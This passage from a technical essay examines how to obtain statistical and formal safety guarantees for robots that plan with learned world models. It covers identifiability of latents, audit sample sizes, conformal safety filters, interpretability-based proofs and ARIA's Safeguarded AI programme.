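Under linear identifiability, a linear safety rule stays linear in the learned latents. Suppose the gripper and the person move along a line. The rule "the person is at least half a meter to the right of the gripper" is then a linear inequality in their positions, with a flat boundary. A linear map keeps that boundary flat, so the rule is still a single linear inequality in the learned latents, which is convenient for a verifier. The engineer still needs labels to find the inequality's coefficients.

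A rotation also preserves distances between whole states, which the planning theorem for LeJEPA showed is enough for planning objectives such as the distance to a goal image. It isn't enough to measure the distance between two particular things, but it does allow a crude substitute. Suppose one latent unit is 30 centimeters for both the gripper and the person, and they are 1.4 meters apart in a reference photograph, which is three units more than the rule requires. If the whole state stays within r units of the photograph's state, their separation can change by at most √2·r. Staying within 2.1 units is therefore safe, even if the rotation is unknown.

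The substitute is far too cautious for ordinary work. In a world with 20 independent latents, two random states are typically about 6.3 units apart. The robot would have to stop when the cup moved or the lights changed, even if the person was across the room.

When latents are identified up to signed permutation, each has its own meaning, but the theorem doesn't establish which latent represents the person or which direction is positive. A wrong sign alone can be dangerous. If the gripper and the person are both at position 1, they are touching, but software that has the person's sign reversed places the person at −1 and calculates a gap of two units.

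Even the strongest kind of identifiability doesn't remove the need for a check against labeled data. Two exact labels may be enough to find the right latent, but they are too few to estimate well how often the finished rule will be wrong.

### What a one-in-a-million bound takes

The approximate theorem for LeJEPA gave a mean squared error of at most 0.14 in the worked example with two latents. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average at most 1/k of the time, so the chance that the error is larger than one unit is at most 14%. If the rule allows an error of only half a unit, the bound rises to 56%.

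To bring the 14% down to one in a million, the mean squared error has to fall to 0.000001. With ρ = 0.9, one way to get there is an alignment loss within 0.00000009 of its minimum of 0.4, together with a whitening error below 0.0007. Even confirming that training had reached this point would be impractical, because the squared distance between successive representations varies by about 0.4 from pair to pair, and measuring its average that precisely would take around 20 trillion independent pairs of frames.

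Markov's inequality is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. If the error were a single Gaussian variable, a mean squared error of 0.14 would put the chance of exceeding one unit at 0.8%, and a mean squared error of 0.042 would lower it to one in a million. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error is Gaussian, and the nonlinear part can include terms such as z² − 1, which takes extreme values more often than a Gaussian does.

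An audit can bound low mismatch rates more directly. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 independent cases and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% for cases drawn from the same distribution. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 3 million cases with no mismatch, or 4.7 million with one.

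For the bound to apply to jobs, each case has to be a whole job, because neighboring frames aren't independent. Three million one-minute jobs take 5.7 years of continuous recording. The reference measurements also have to be extremely reliable. If the motion-capture system lost track of the person in one job out of 100,000, the audit would contain about 30 false mismatches for someone to investigate.

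So the audit route is resource-intensive but possible, while the average-error route is not feasible at this level. The calculation would not apply to an exact theorem, which would make the error zero, but no real training run reaches the exact optimum.

### Guarantees that work on any latents

A safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and switches to a backup, such as stopping, if the action looks dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that such a filter can have a statistical guarantee on any latents, however badly mixed.

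In conformal calibration, the engineer collects 999 labeled hazards, meaning actions that would have led to an unrecoverable state, and a classifier gives each one a danger score. The filter then blocks any action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring hazard. A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below all the others and gets past the filter is one in 1,000. A bound of one in a million requires 999,999 labeled hazards.

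The bound is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 95% confident about one particular set, an engineer has to allow for a rate about three times as high, which agrees with the three million cases above.

A planner that rarely proposes hazardous actions can reduce the number of labeled hazards needed. If it proposes one once in 1,000 times, and the filter misses at most one hazard in 1,000, a hazardous action gets through about once per million proposals. Achieving that miss rate takes 999 labeled hazards, which an engineer could stage or simulate. But staged hazards have to resemble those the robot will meet, and a volunteer pretending to stumble may not move like someone who really stumbles.

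Poor latents make the filter refuse more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains one hazard and 50 safe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 51. They call the share of all safe actions that fall in cells containing a hazard the overlap, and prove that it is the smallest share such a filter can refuse without accepting any recorded hazard.

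One study compared three designs on a visual navigation task: a classifier on top of a frozen world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. At the same guaranteed level of safety, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This challenges both strategies, because the most useful latents for the filter came from neither identifiability nor an audit of the planner's model. However, the separate encoder is specific to one set of labels, so an engineer who changes the safety rule has to label the data again.

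*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates both links between a proof and the world, the model's predictions and the classifier of unsafe states. Its system, SLS², uses a JEPA similar to LeWM. SLS² measures the JEPA's errors on held-out transitions and uses them to calculate a region around each predicted state that should contain the real latent. If a plan of T steps may fail with probability at most δ, each step may fail with probability at most δ/T. A separately calibrated classifier marks the unsafe part of latent space, and the planner has to keep every predicted region entirely outside that part.

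The robot ran 35 trials on each of three simulated tasks. It respected the safety limit in every trial on an arm task and a rope task, and in 33 of 35 trials (94.29%) when it carried a cube below a height limit. On the cube task, versions of the method that ignored prediction errors respected the limit in at most 31% of trials. The method clearly helps, but 35 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 8.2%, at 95% confidence. The two failures on the cube task mean that its trials rule out only failure rates above about 17%.

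The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, meaning that no ordering of the combined cases is more likely than another. Planning may violate this assumption, because a planner searches for plans that the classifier accepts and may find the states where the classifier is wrong. Nath and colleagues collected calibration data from varied starting points and goals and kept the planner close to familiar latents, which should reduce the problem but doesn't prove it is gone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) relies on the same assumption for a robot that has to avoid spilling a bottle.

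### Beyond the tested states

The best argument for identifiability is that a theorem can cover states nobody has labeled. If the latents are an exact linear function of the true variables, a formula fitted to people standing upright also works for people crouching, whereas auditing the model only on upright people doesn't establish that it will.

This advantage has limits. The theorem describes the best encoder for the training distribution, so it helps little if crouching was missing from the training videos too. The approximate theorem bounds only the average error, so with a mean squared error of 0.14, the model could be wrong by 3.7 units in 1% of states and perfect in the rest. The bound gives little assurance of safety if those 1% are the moments when someone lunges toward the gripper.

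An audit examines the trained model and doesn't need a Gaussian world, but it assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. An engineer can at least watch for violations of that assumption, for example by counting how often unfamiliar images arrive.

Some theorems give explicit limits on how far a model can be trusted outside its data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) bounds the gap between the total reward a new policy earns in the world model and in the real environment. The bound grows with the model's average errors under the old policy, which developers can measure. It also grows as the new policy departs from the old one.

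The theorem covers only small changes to the policy. The new policy must multiply the probability of any action by less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor applied to a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a common value for long tasks, an action's probability can rise by at most about 1% of its original value. A developer could extend the guarantee by taking many small steps and collecting new data after each one. The practical algorithm discourages large changes but does not forbid them. It did well on 57 Atari games, where collecting new data is easy and mistakes are harmless.

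### Turning an explanation into a proof

Audits could contribute more to a guarantee if their explanations led to proofs about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

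The researchers worked out how the models do this. A model gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number that gets the most. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy produces a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
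|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Treat the model as three separate paths | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also simplify the paths, using the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Reducing computation further loses much more accuracy, because the proof must assume the worst case for every part of the model that the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the possible error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up.

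This approach avoids the problem of multiple explanations. Two auditors can start from incompatible explanations of the same network, and if both proofs are valid, both bounds are true. A poor explanation only makes the bound looser. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely, so how tight the bound is also measures how good the explanation is.

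For the robot, though, such a proof would help mainly with the risk inside the model. Finding the largest of four numbers is a precisely defined task, and a computer can list all 16.8 million inputs, but there is no comparable definition of every image that contains a person. A compact proof could show that a network never brings two latent variables closer than some limit, but we would still need measurements to show that those variables correspond to a gripper and a person. The bounds would also have to be much tighter, since a guarantee of 95.31% allows about one failure in 21.

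### Learning models that a verifier can check

Another approach is to make verification part of training. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a world model, estimate how far it differs from the environment, and update both the model and the proof as they gather data. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracked the model's local error would mark the route as uncertified.

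Delgrange suggests that a language model describe an unfamiliar environment in a short program that existing verification tools can read. The verifier reports any counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. People could read the program, and its variables would have names from the start.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. The variables' names can also mislead, because a language model can label a variable "distance to worker" even if the robot's sensors don't measure that distance correctly.

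### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA has made the largest shift toward explicit models. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with a thesis in early 2024. ARIA initially wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explains why the programme dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

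Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million intended for machine learning went instead to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Under the new plan, AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and a small trusted program checks the proofs. People review the specifications and assumptions instead of reading millions of lines of proof, because an error there could make a valid proof misleading. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. The plan still uses neural networks, but mostly as controllers for the verifier to check or as a way of finding proofs.

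Using a formal model written by people largely avoids the problem of interpreting latents in the world model. When a formal model contains a variable called person_position, the people who wrote and reviewed it determine its meaning, and no rotation can mix it with the cup's position. The developer needs neither an identifiability theorem nor a sparse autoencoder to find it. But someone has to write an accurate model, which is feasible for a robot arm's mechanics but harder for the behavior of the person beside it. A formal model can account for the person by permitting a wide range of movements, though this makes the robot more cautious.

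### From the sensors to the model's variables

Even with a formal world model, software has to assign a value to person_position at each moment, and if the robot relies on a camera, that software will probably be a neural network. The predicate mismatch is then in the perception system instead of the world model. Showing that dangerous misreadings occur in fewer than one job in a million still takes about three million labeled jobs.

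The move does make the problem easier to manage. The perception network has one clearly defined output, in meters, which an auditor can compare with motion capture. An engineer can retrain the network without touching the world model. If tests show that its errors are almost always below 10 centimeters, the verifier can assume the person is somewhere within 10 centimeters of the estimate.

In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of caution in a learned latent space. Checking a single estimated state gave a verdict of safe in 48.5% of evaluations, while checking every state within the range of uncertainty did so in 44.4%. They describe the 4.1-percentage-point difference as false certifications by the single-state check. The gap varied by a factor of up to 12 between safety constraints, so one fixed margin would have been too small for some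 and larger than necessary for others.

ARIA's plan also includes monitors that check whether incoming observations agree with the formal model. Such a monitor could flag a person who appears to move at 10 meters per second, but without information from another sensor, it could not detect someone the camera misses entirely.

Redundant sensors could also reduce the testing needed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one dangerous approach in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both would miss one in a million. About 3,000 tests of each sensor could support the 1-in-1,000 figures. But independence is hard to establish, because dust might blind both sensors at once. Ruling out shared failures at a rate of one in a million by testing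 alone would take the same three million cases as before.

ARIA's first applications largely avoid this difficulty. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading example is a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall's inputs are bits, so the formal model can use them directly as its variables. ARIA hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices, where instruments must supply the values. A robot that must find a person in a camera image is among the hardest cases, because no instrument reads "distance to a person" directly from the pixels.
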